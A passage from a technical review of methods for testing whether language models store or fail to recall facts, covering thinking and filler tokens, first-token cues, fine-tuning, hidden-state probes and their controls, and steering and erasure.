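Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistently correct with thinking. This rules out, for those models, the explanation that thinking helps by making answers more varied, so that one is eventually right. The Gemma 3 models, which were merely prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. It is harder to tell whether thinking retrieves a stored fact or derives it from others. The researchers favour retrieval because the questions need no chain of reasoning and the gains are concentrated among encoded facts. They acknowledge that derivation would partly predict the same concentration, since a model that lacks a fact probably lacks related ones too.

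To test the mechanism more directly, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The filler contains nothing to reason from, so the extra computation alone must have helped the model retrieve facts it had stored. On the first set, however, performance declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

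Real thinking helped more than filler, partly because it led the model to recall related facts. With thinking turned off, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model its own list with the tenth king removed, and it again answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. The names of nine kings don't imply the name of the tenth, so Birendra's name must have come from the model's weights.

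An everyday fact, by contrast, can often be inferred from a few others. A model could reason that the drawer is in the kitchen, the kitchen is in the house, the person is outside and the door is locked, and conclude that the key is out of reach. This would show that it had stored facts about kitchens and doors, but not that it had stored anything about locked-out people and drawers, or that the conclusion was available when it recommended the spare key. The distinction may not matter much for repairing the model, since it can reach the fact without new training text in either case, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who plans to look for the fact in the hidden states.

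Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the first set of questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact stated in the thinking was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when they compared attempts at the same question. A wrong answer after thinking is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing.

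### Giving the model the start of the answer

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026) starts the responses of 16 open models with the first token of the correct answer and lets the models continue, much as people often recall a word when someone supplies its first sound. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. Random first tokens lowered accuracy, as did plausible but wrong ones in the models checked.

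The cue itself gives away information about the answer. A model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris from the letter "P" alone. To control for this, the researchers used a crossed-cue test. They paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's likely candidates, and compared tokens that the model had rated about equally probable. If the cue worked only as a hint, the model should be equally confident after either token. Instead, the four models tested were more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of questions.

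Chance is 50%, so the effect is real but not large. If a model recognised the correct start in some share $r$ of questions and had no preference in the rest, it would favour the correct start $r + (1-r)/2$ of the time. On that simple assumption, 60–67% means recognition in about 20–33% of questions. Partial knowledge would also count as recognition here. For example, a model that has learned only that the city is French could favour "P" over "L" on that basis. The preference persisted under finer matching of answer types in the one model the researchers tested this way.

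The researchers also tested whether the model could find the same answers without the cue. In 16 attempts at step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1 8B found the answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. So the cue does tend to pick out facts the model can produce without it, though one correct answer in 16 attempts can be luck. The method is little use for fixing errors, because someone has to know the answer to supply the cue. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try possible first characters itself, it usually continued more confidently from the start of its own wrong answer than from the start of the right one.

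### Answers a model ranks first but does not produce

A model may fail to produce an answer that it would pick out from a list. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a question by ranking. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and measure

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The value of $K$ depends on how one scores the model's answers. Gemma 2 9B had six candidate answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Two were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model was most likely to write "BMW", the name of a company that makes an engine also called the B58. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of writing it ranked 3 of the 8 pairs correctly. Scoring by the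 probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct ranked 5 correctly. A probe reading the hidden states ranked all 8 correctly.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best score based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had added it to the list themselves. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count that also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%.

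Some of these successes could be accidental. With six candidates, a random order puts both correct ones on top one time in 15. The Volvo example also has an easy shortcut, since both correct answers repeat a word from the question. But the probe can't have learned the answers in training, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on different facts, and chance doesn't explain why it outscored the other methods for every model and every kind of fact they tried. The result limits what any test that relies on asking the model can show, since even 1,000 wrong answers don't prove that the fact is missing. Testers without access to hidden states may still get better rankings by asking the model to judge candidate answers, which in every case worked better than ranking them by the model's probability of writing them.

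### When fine-tuning draws knowledge out and when it teaches

If no prompt works, a researcher can fine-tune the model on some examples and test it again. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so if the model then succeeds, the training may have either drawn out a stored fact (elicitation) or added it (teaching).

The standard precaution is to test on facts that were not in the tuning examples. Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) did this in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, using a collection of 1.33 million commonsense statements about everyday objects and events, such as where one finds a nail. The statements cover 23 types of relation. They fine-tuned T5-11B, an older model, on three examples of each type, 69 in all, and tested it on objects and events that were not in the training set. Human raters accepted 75.7% of the statements it produced, compared with 86.4%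 after training on the full set. Sixty-nine examples can't have taught the model about thousands of other things, so Da and colleagues conclude that the tuning mostly taught it how to express what it had learned in pretraining.

A comparison with GPT-3 supports this view. Raters accepted 39.9% of its statements when the prompt included no examples and 71.7% when it included three, with no change to the model's weights. However, acceptance is a loose standard. When asked what might stop someone from taking an animal to the vet, the tuned model answered that the person doesn't have time, which would be acceptable for almost any activity.

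In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted encyclopaedic facts by how often PaLM 2-S, a Google model, produced them under many different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on one category at a time and tested it on other facts. Tuning on facts the model sometimes got right raised its accuracy on similar test facts to 69.9%, against 52.9% after tuning on facts it never got right. On test facts it had never got right, accuracy stayed between 0.4% and 3.2% whichever category it was tuned on. Fine-tuning therefore made the model more reliable on facts it sometimes got right, but recovered almost none of the facts that prompting had missed altogether.

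Tuning a model on facts it lacks may also cause the kind of recall failure the researcher is trying to diagnose. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model long enough for it to learn the unknown facts, its accuracy on well-known test facts was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped early.

Accuracy before and after tuning doesn't separate elicitation from teaching, because both can start and end at the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs on the way:

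$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, which measures in bits how unexpected the correct answer was. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the losses are 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits and the final test loss is 0.5. The total excess over the test loss is 2.5 bits, all from the first example, as one would expect if that example only showed the model which of its existing skills to use. Another model might start at 3 bits, average 1.75 over 1,000 examples and also finish at 0.5. It would have absorbed 1,250 bits, which looks much more like learning something new from the examples.

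Teaching also requires examples that cover every fact the task depends on. If a task depends on 100 unrelated facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to show them all. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model may also improve quickly at first just by learning the expected format, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. They derive these patterns from simplified models of learning, and real fine-tuning will follow them less closely.

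### Adapting the tests to everyday facts

The passage test has no direct equivalent for commonsense knowledge, because usually no page states the fact. The nearest substitute is a short story that stops just before the fact matters, such as "Maya has locked herself out, the spare key is in the kitchen drawer, and so she…" A sensible continuation would be good evidence that the model can draw on the fact. A foolish one would be weaker evidence than a failure to complete a Wikipedia passage, since the model may never have read anything like the story.

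Everyday questions also tend to have two possible answers, so the scoring rules of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* are unreliable for them. A model that guesses at random between "yes" and "no" gets more than half of eight responses right 36% of the time. It would pass at least one of two encoding tasks 59% of the time and all four knowledge tasks only 2% of the time. Most facts would then look stored but not recalled, even though the model had stored none of them. A model that always says "no" would produce equally misleading results. The remedy is again to pair questions, one with the key in the drawer and one with it in the garden shed, and to count a success only when the model gets both right.

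First-token cueing fails for a similar reason. If the answer is "drive", the first token is the whole answer. A researcher could still supply "drive" and see whether the explanation that follows mentions that the car has to be there. The researcher could then supply "drive" for the gift-card errand, where the car doesn't have to be there.

Fine-tuning tests of commonsense knowledge need a stricter separation between tuning and test facts than tests of encyclopaedic knowledge do. Learning who founded one company doesn't help a model work out who founded another. But a model tuned on examples about taking a car to have its tyres changed could learn the general rule that the object has to be where the work happens, and then answer the car wash question correctly even if it didn't know the rule before. The tuning examples should therefore avoid the whole kind of constraint under test. They could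 involve opening hours or heavy furniture, and teach only the habit of checking whether a plan will work.

If a model answers the direct question correctly in both versions without thinking, a missing fact is no longer a good explanation of its original mistake. Prompt changes that lead it to answer the car wash question correctly are evidence for the same conclusion. The mistake could still come from training text that never showed the fact in use. Researchers can test that kind of explanation in experiments with invented biographies, where they control every mention of a fact. If the model succeeds only with thinking, it has at least what it needs to work out the answer. If it fails every fair version, a representational deficit becomes more likely, and how much more likely depends on how many versions the researcher tried.

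## Probing the hidden states, and why the result does not settle the question

A researcher with access to the hidden states can look for the fact there if no fair question gets the model to state it, or if the model states it when asked directly but ignores it on the original question. The usual tool is a probe, which is trained to predict a property from the hidden states while the model's weights stay fixed. A probe can find information that is missing from the model's answer, as one did for the maker of the Volvo B58. But finding the information doesn't show that the model uses it, and a probe can also miss information that is there.

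### How to train a probe

A probe can only be trained to detect a property that varies between questions. The fact that people locked out of a house can't reach things inside it is true in every question, so the researcher has to probe for something it implies about each case, such as whether the person can reach the spare key.

A probe can also succeed by detecting the word "shed" if the key is within reach whenever the question mentions a shed and out of reach whenever it mentions a drawer. Adding questions about people locked inside the house fixes this, because they can reach the drawer but not the shed.

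| | Person locked out | Person locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the kitchen drawer | out of reach | within reach |
| Key in the garden shed | within reach | out of reach |

Now neither the place nor the person's side of the door predicts the label by itself. A linear classifier given only which words appear in the question could get at most three of the four combinations right.

The researcher runs the model on several hundred such questions and saves the hidden state at each layer for one position, normally the last token before the answer. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so the one at "spare" cannot reflect the drawer, which comes later in the question. *LUMOS* (2026) instead attaches a correct or incorrect answer to each question and trains one classifier per layer to predict, from the hidden state at the last token, whether the answer is correct.

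The classifier is usually a logistic regression,

$$p(\text{within reach}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A hidden state in Qwen3-14B has 5,120 numbers, so the probe has 5,120 weights. With only 500 questions it can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones, and its accuracy on the questions it trained on means nothing.

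The test therefore has to use new questions, and preferably new scenarios and wordings. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show a good way to do this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked small models whether a conclusion followed from some premises, using 30 logical structures that each appeared in 20 topics. They trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each structure in turn.

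They also chose the layer using the training structures alone. Choosing it by test accuracy would inflate the result. If 40 layers held no relevant information and their probes erred independently, the best probe would still score about 61% by luck on 100 yes-or-no test questions. Real layers resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller, but choosing the layer on a separate set of questions removes it.

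For Qwen3-0.6B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. A measure of word overlap reached 0.759 and a separate text encoder 0.642, which suggests that the model had computed something that wasn't obvious from the text. The probe's AUC was still 0.897 when the invalid conclusions used essentially the same words as the valid ones.

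### Whether the probe did the work itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task on its own and use the hidden states only to tell which words are present. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. They then built a control task by giving each word a random part of speech and keeping it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in the language supports such a label, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label. They defined

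$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

(This selectivity belongs to a probe. It is unrelated to the selectivity that Li and colleagues measured in a model's answers.)

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (the selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra, non-linear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), so its higher accuracy may only mean that it makes the word easier to identify.

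Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits Alice must send for Bob to recover them. If the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, a short message will do. One version, the online code, sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each block:

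$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{block } i+1 \mid \text{hidden states})$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1$ is the size of the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. Suppose there are 400 yes-or-no labels, which would take 400 bits to encode without a probe. If 50 labels are enough to train a probe that predicts the rest at 0.2 bits each, the total is 50 + 70 = 120 bits. If the probe is no better than guessing until it has 300 labels, the total is 300 + 20 = 320 bits, even though both probes end up equally accurate. Donoway and colleagues' measure of what a model absorbs in fine-tuning starts from the same kind of running total.

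Voita and Titov applied the idea to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's first layer, a non-linear probe had similar accuracy on the real parts of speech (97.5%) and the random ones (91.9%), but the real labels took 85 kilobits to send and the random ones 470. (These figures come from a second version of the method, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe itself. The online code gave 96 and 515.) At the layer below, accuracy was higher on the random labels, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the real labels still had the shorter description length.

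*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task, so the best control probe simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst method in the comparison, although other tests indicated that it was the best. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Hidden states that clearly identify each word also make random labels easier to learn.

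For everyday facts, a word-by-word control matters less if the test scenarios are new. A probe that has memorised a random label for "drawer" gains nothing when the test is about wardrobes. A control built around whatever shortcut seems most likely is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from written-out reasoning to predict which ones will produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

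*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that a probe with low selectivity may have relied on some irrelevant feature. Low selectivity doesn't show that the property is absent.

### An early study of physical commonsense

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, tested what language models had learned about everyday objects. They collected human judgements on 50 properties of 514 objects and then on the properties and typical uses of 1,024 objects in photographs. The models judged whether an object has a property (is an accordion squishy?), whether people do a certain thing with an object, and whether an action fits a property (does something you plug in use electricity?).

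BERT, the best of the models, had an F1 score of 0.88 on objects and actions but only 0.37 on actions and properties. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true pairs it finds. Forbes and colleagues found no correlation between these scores and how often people write the words, and concluded that "only new designs—not more data" would let models acquire the skill.

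The evidence for that conclusion was weak. A human expert scored only 0.40 on the same task. The expert did much better than BERT when Forbes and colleagues averaged the scores property by property (0.67 against 0.25), but the expert had judged only 50 items, which leaves very few for each property. The frequency test counted single words, but the relevant measure is how often text connects an action to a property. Forbes and colleagues themselves say that people rarely mention the two together because one implies the other, and this reporting bias is a limitation of the training data.

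Forbes and colleagues also retrained all of BERT on the task, because it did poorly otherwise. Their study therefore wasn't a probe in the sense used here, since the results combine what BERT already represented with what it learned from their examples.

The prediction has not held up well. BERT's training data contained 3.3 billion words, while Llama 3.1's contained more than 15 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues' couch and lamp questions require a similar inference, from an object's weight to what a person can do with it, and across their 100 scenarios DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the human raters. More data can't be the whole explanation, since models have also grown and developers now train them further on instructions and feedback. The remaining failures often look different. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a chatbot calls the car wash question "trickier than it sounds",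 recommends walking, and adds that the only reason to drive would be something like a mobility problem.

### What a successful probe may have found

A probe can score perfectly by detecting the format of a question. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they labelled deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe distinguished the three with 100% accuracy. They then removed from the hidden states whatever they could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

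They conclude that the probe had detected format and that no separate representation of reasoning modes remained. The original 100% is worthless as evidence of such a representation, but the fall to chance can't rule one out. Every deductive question came from one benchmark, every inductive question from another and every abductive question from the third, so removing the differences between benchmarks necessarily removed the differences between reasoning modes too. To separate the two, each benchmark would have to contain all three kinds of reasoning.

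One of their supporting results also looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. But only the abductive questions had two options, so it should have identified all of those and half of the rest, scoring about 67%.

The same mistake is easy to make when probing for commonsense. If the questions with a hidden constraint come from one dataset and the questions without one come from another, a probe can separate them even if the hidden states contain no information about constraints. Paired questions prevent this.

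A probe may also succeed by detecting a related property instead of the one being tested. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a probe for grammatical category may really be identifying the word, since many words almost always belong to one category. They reverse the procedure by predicting the hidden states from a list of features, then measuring how much worse the prediction gets when each feature is left out. In their text and speech models, grammar and word identity each improved the prediction in ways the other didn't. The same method could test whether adding "within reach" as a feature predicts the hidden states better than the words in the question alone.

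The probe may also be detecting features of the model's written answer. When Villuri and colleagues let models write their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predicted whether answers to new material were correct at least as well as the probes. This is a reason to take the hidden state before the answer begins.

A linear probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated inputs from pairs of numbers and fed them to a network with random weights. Once the hidden layer had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, because a large enough set of random combinations nearly always includes enough information for the probe to do so. They suggest also checking how much of the variation in the hidden states the probed property accounts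 for. In a simulated network with 1,024 units, the property accounted for 99% of the variation after training with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% with random weights.

That extra check is too strict for diagnosing one wrong answer. A language model's hidden state encodes much more than the location of a key, so this property should account for very little of the variation. A comparison with an untrained copy of the same model is more useful. The untrained copy might combine "locked in" with "shed" in a way that a linear probe can read, which would defeat the purpose of the four-way design above. But it has not learned that a wardrobe is normally indoors and a greenhouse is not, so a probe trained on drawers and sheds and tested on wardrobes and greenhouses should succeed only with the trained model.

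A probe can find something close to its target without finding the target itself. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a task that requires tracking the contents of several boxes. Their probe could often read the initial contents (54–87% accuracy) but rarely the contents after they had changed (0–29%). Likewise, a probe for the spare key could find the key's stated location without finding whether anyone can get to it.

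### Right in the hidden state, wrong in the answer

Even if the probe passes all these checks and is right on exactly the questions the model gets wrong, it doesn't follow that the information gets lost between the hidden state and the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha use a small example to show why.

Let $Z$ be the correct answer, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model's final hidden state is $Z$, and its scores for answers 0 and 1 are $0$ and $Z-2$, respectively. The model gives the answer with the higher score.

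| Correct answer $Z$ | Hidden state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

The model always answers 0. A probe of its hidden state recovers the correct answer every time, even when the model is wrong. But the model's scores also determine the correct answer, since the score for 1 is −1 when the answer is 1 and −2 when it is 0. The model errs because it compares the two scores without adjusting for its bias towards 0. Adding 1.5 to the score for 1 would correct every error.

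In general, if $R$ is the final hidden state, $S$ the scores and $\hat Z$ the model's answer, then

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat Z)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the correct answer, in bits. In the example the three values are 0, 0 and 1. Comparing a probe with the model's answers compares the first value with the last, so it can't show at which step the uncertainty came in. To find out, the researcher has to train a second decoder on the scores.

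Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public weights from many points in training. Each prompt paired six names with tasks, added some distracting text and then asked for one person's task. Because the facts were in the prompt, this tests the use of given information rather than stored commonsense. Among 193 errors at the end of training, the hidden-state decoder identified the right task in 14.0% of cases and the score decoder in 18.1%. A finer measure that also accounts for the decoders' confidence showed no detectable difference between them.

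The experiment doesn't support the claim that information was lost before the scores, but it does little to rule it out. Neither decoder did much better than the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six tasks in the prompt. Early in training, the score decoder did clearly better than the hidden-state decoder on the finer measure. The scores can't contain more information than the hidden state, because the model computes them from it. With only 20 training examples per task, the hidden-state decoder probably failed to extract the information that was there.

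In another experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the hidden state away from the model's wrong answer and towards a different one, using directions taken from the probe's weights. At step 8,000 of training, pushing towards the correct answer, which the researchers supplied, repaired 239 of 298 errors. Pushing towards the probe's answer repaired 56, and a random push repaired 12. At the end of training, step 143,000, the same three pushes repaired 241, 174 and 21 of 271 errors.

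The early result shows that the model could already respond to a push at that layer. It also puts an upper limit on the probe's accuracy. When the probe was right, the two targeted pushes were identical, so the probe must have been wrong on any error that only the supplied answer repaired. There were at least 239 − 56 = 183 of those, so the probe was wrong on at least 61% of the early errors and, by the same calculation, at least 25% of the late ones.

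These repairs don't show that the model normally uses the information. Supplying the correct answer may work whether or not the model already had it, and a push can create an effect that doesn't occur in ordinary use. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) distinguishes extracting information from using it, a distinction it traces partly to work on amnesic probing, which removes a property from the hidden states to see whether behaviour changes.

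### When adjusting the scores closes the gap

Some real models behave like the toy model that always answers 0. Villuri and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered "yes" to every one. Its accuracy was therefore exactly 50%, while the probe's AUC was 0.964. The gap between these figures overstates how much knowledge was hidden, because the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887 without a probe. That difference was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was always large enough to produce a "yes".

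Villuri and colleagues fixed this by requiring a larger score difference before counting the answer as "yes". They set the threshold using other logical structures, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about 82%, mainly by shifting the scores in the same way. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank to just 0.008.

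Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, made a similar correction without using any correct answers. Their models had to label statements as true, false or unknown, and Qwen3.5-9B labelled 999 of 1,000 as unknown. To correct this, the researchers added a fixed number to each label's score, choosing the numbers so that the three labels would come out equally often on a separate set of questions.

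| | Unknown | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | −3.49 | −5.89 | −6.18 |
| Adjustment | 0 | +3.25 | +1.55 |
| New score | −3.49 | −2.64 | −4.63 |

The same adjustments apply to every question, so they can't teach the model which statements are true, but accuracy still rose from 33.3% to 60.2%. The probe reached 83.0%, so the adjustment closed a little over half the gap. As few as 25 unlabelled examples gave nearly as large a gain. The researcher must know how often each label should occur, and the scores must already contain some information. The method gave no reliable improvement for two Pythia models.

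Before anyone claims that a model has hidden knowledge, a car wash study should check whether an adjustment that corrects the car wash answer also changes the model's answers about errands that don't need the car. A model might always say "walk" and still favour walking less when the errand needs the car. Li and colleagues found something like this in Qwen3-32B, whose score at 10 metres was +4.9 for the car wash and +8.4 for the coffee shop, where a higher score favours walking. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 6.6 would correct the car wash answer. But the coffee score also falls with distance, so the model would then recommend driving to some coffee shops that it now recommends walking to. If an adjustment corrects the car wash answer only by making the model favour driving in general, the model still isn't taking the errand into account.

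Some gaps remain after the scores are adjusted. If a well-controlled probe can separate the cases and the scores can't, the hidden states contain information that the scores don't reflect in an equally simple form. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite a related report that models can encode the direction of cause and effect but fail to express it in yes-or-no answers.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

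According to *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), low probe accuracy can mean either that the model hasn't captured the information or that a linear probe can't extract it. The researcher may also have looked in the wrong place. In Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues' probe performed close to chance up to layer 4 but reached an AUC of about 0.95 by layer 16, so someone who probed only layer 4 would have found almost nothing. Training the probe on too few examples can have the same effect.

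Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found cases where a model could be made to give answers that simple decoders couldn't read from its hidden states. Nadaf computed a function vector by averaging a model's hidden states on prompts with 15 worked examples of a task, such as naming the capitals of countries, and subtracting the average for prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the hidden state for a new prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples.

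With the vector added at an early layer, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital in up to 88% of cases. Nadaf then tried to read the capital from the hidden states of the unaltered model, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to earlier layers. Even at the best layer, the capital was among the ten top-scoring tokens in only 5.6% of cases. The vector worked but the logit lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models.

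A non-linear probe recovered the information in five of the ten cases. For capitals in Llama, the share of items with the answer in the top ten rose from 5.6% to 39.6%. In the clearest case, the probe identified the first letter of a word 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried, but three of these concern the colours of objects, where the test could hardly have detected anything because a list of ten colours includes most of the common ones. The probes had the right colour in their top ten 82–88% of the time, and the control probes did at least as well, at 88–99%.

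Another weakness of the comparison is that steering counted as a success if the right word appeared anywhere in a short continuation, usually of up to five tokens, while the lens was checked only for the next token. When Nadaf applied the lens to Llama's steered states, the capital was still decoded in at most 7.8% of cases. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the two measures were probably scoring different things, which may account for some of the reported gap.

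The main result is still a useful warning that a probe can't show that a fact is missing from the weights, because it can only examine what the model computes on a particular question. The decoders read hidden states from runs without the vector, when the model may not have been looking up capitals. Llama must have stored the capitals, because the same vector served for every country and so can't have supplied the individual answers. The simplest explanation is that they were inactive until the vector made the model do the task.

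The best safeguard is to run the same probe on a question that the model answers correctly. Suppose the model is right when asked directly whether the person can reach the key. The information must then be in the hidden states at some point, and a probe at the last layer should find it just before the answer, because the model's own scoring step is linear apart from a rescaling. If the probe fails on this direct question, the probe is at fault. If it succeeds but then fails on the locksmith question at every layer and likely position, the model probably stores the fact but does not activate it on the locksmith question.

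### What each result permits one to conclude

The table applies when the researcher used paired questions, tested the probe on new scenarios and chose the layer using separate data. The "direct question" is whether the person can reach the key. The "original question" is whether the person should use the spare key or call a locksmith.

| Probe result | What one may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
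| The probe beats guessing, but a control task, the words alone or an untrained model does as well | Nothing about the fact | Whether a better-designed probe would find it |
| The probe beats every control on the original question, and the model's answer scores also separate the two versions | The information reaches the scores, and a bias towards one answer may explain the error | Whether the model responds to the fact or to something that goes with it |
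| The probe beats every control on the original question, but the answer scores don't separate the two versions | The hidden states contain information that the scores don't show in a simple form | Whether the model uses it, which requires changing the hidden states |
| The probe succeeds on the direct question and fails on the original one | The fact is probably stored but not active on the original question | Whether it is present in another form or at another position |
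| The probe fails on the direct question, although the model answers it correctly | The probe is inadequate | Everything about the original error |
| The probe fails on both questions, and the model fails every fair version of the direct question | A representational deficit is more likely, especially if the same kind of probe works for similar facts | Whether another input would bring the fact out, and whether the training text or the model's size is to blame |

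## Changing the hidden states to see whether the answer changes

To find out whether the spare key's location affects the answer, researchers alter the hidden states while the model is answering. They can remove a piece of information (erasure), add some amount of it (steering) or copy in a hidden state from another run (patching). If the answer changes, something in the altered state affected it. Showing that the fact under study caused the change is harder, because the researchers may have damaged the model or inserted an answer themselves.

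### How to erase, steer and patch

In a simplified example, the hidden state has only two numbers. The first is negative when the person can't reach the key and positive when they can. The second represents everything else about the question. With the key in the kitchen drawer the state is (−2, 5), and with the key in the garden shed it is (2, 1).

Erasure subtracts the part of the state that lies along a direction $v$ of length 1:

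$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

Here $v$ is (1, 0), so (−2, 5) becomes (0, 5), and the later layers receive a state that no longer distinguishes a key within reach from one out of reach. In a real model, $v$ comes from a probe's weights or from the average difference between the hidden states for the two versions. The researcher erases the component along $v$ from the hidden states for both versions. If the model's scores for "locksmith" and "spare key" depended on the version before the erasure but not after it, the model was using something that lay along $v$.

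Steering adds a multiple of the direction $v$ to the state, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. With $\alpha = 4$, the drawer state becomes (2, 5), so only the first number changes. Patching replaces the whole state with the donor's. Copying the shed state into the drawer question gives (2, 1), so the second number changes too. If the second number encodes a bias towards one answer, the patch copies that bias along with the fact.

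Any damage to a hidden state can change the answer, so erasure should be compared with erasing random directions. The comparison should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions, because matching the number alone may not be enough. In a hidden state of 5,120 numbers, one random direction accounts on average for 1/5,120 of the squared length, while a direction chosen because it separates two groups of questions may account for far more. For steering, the natural control is adding a random vector of the same length.

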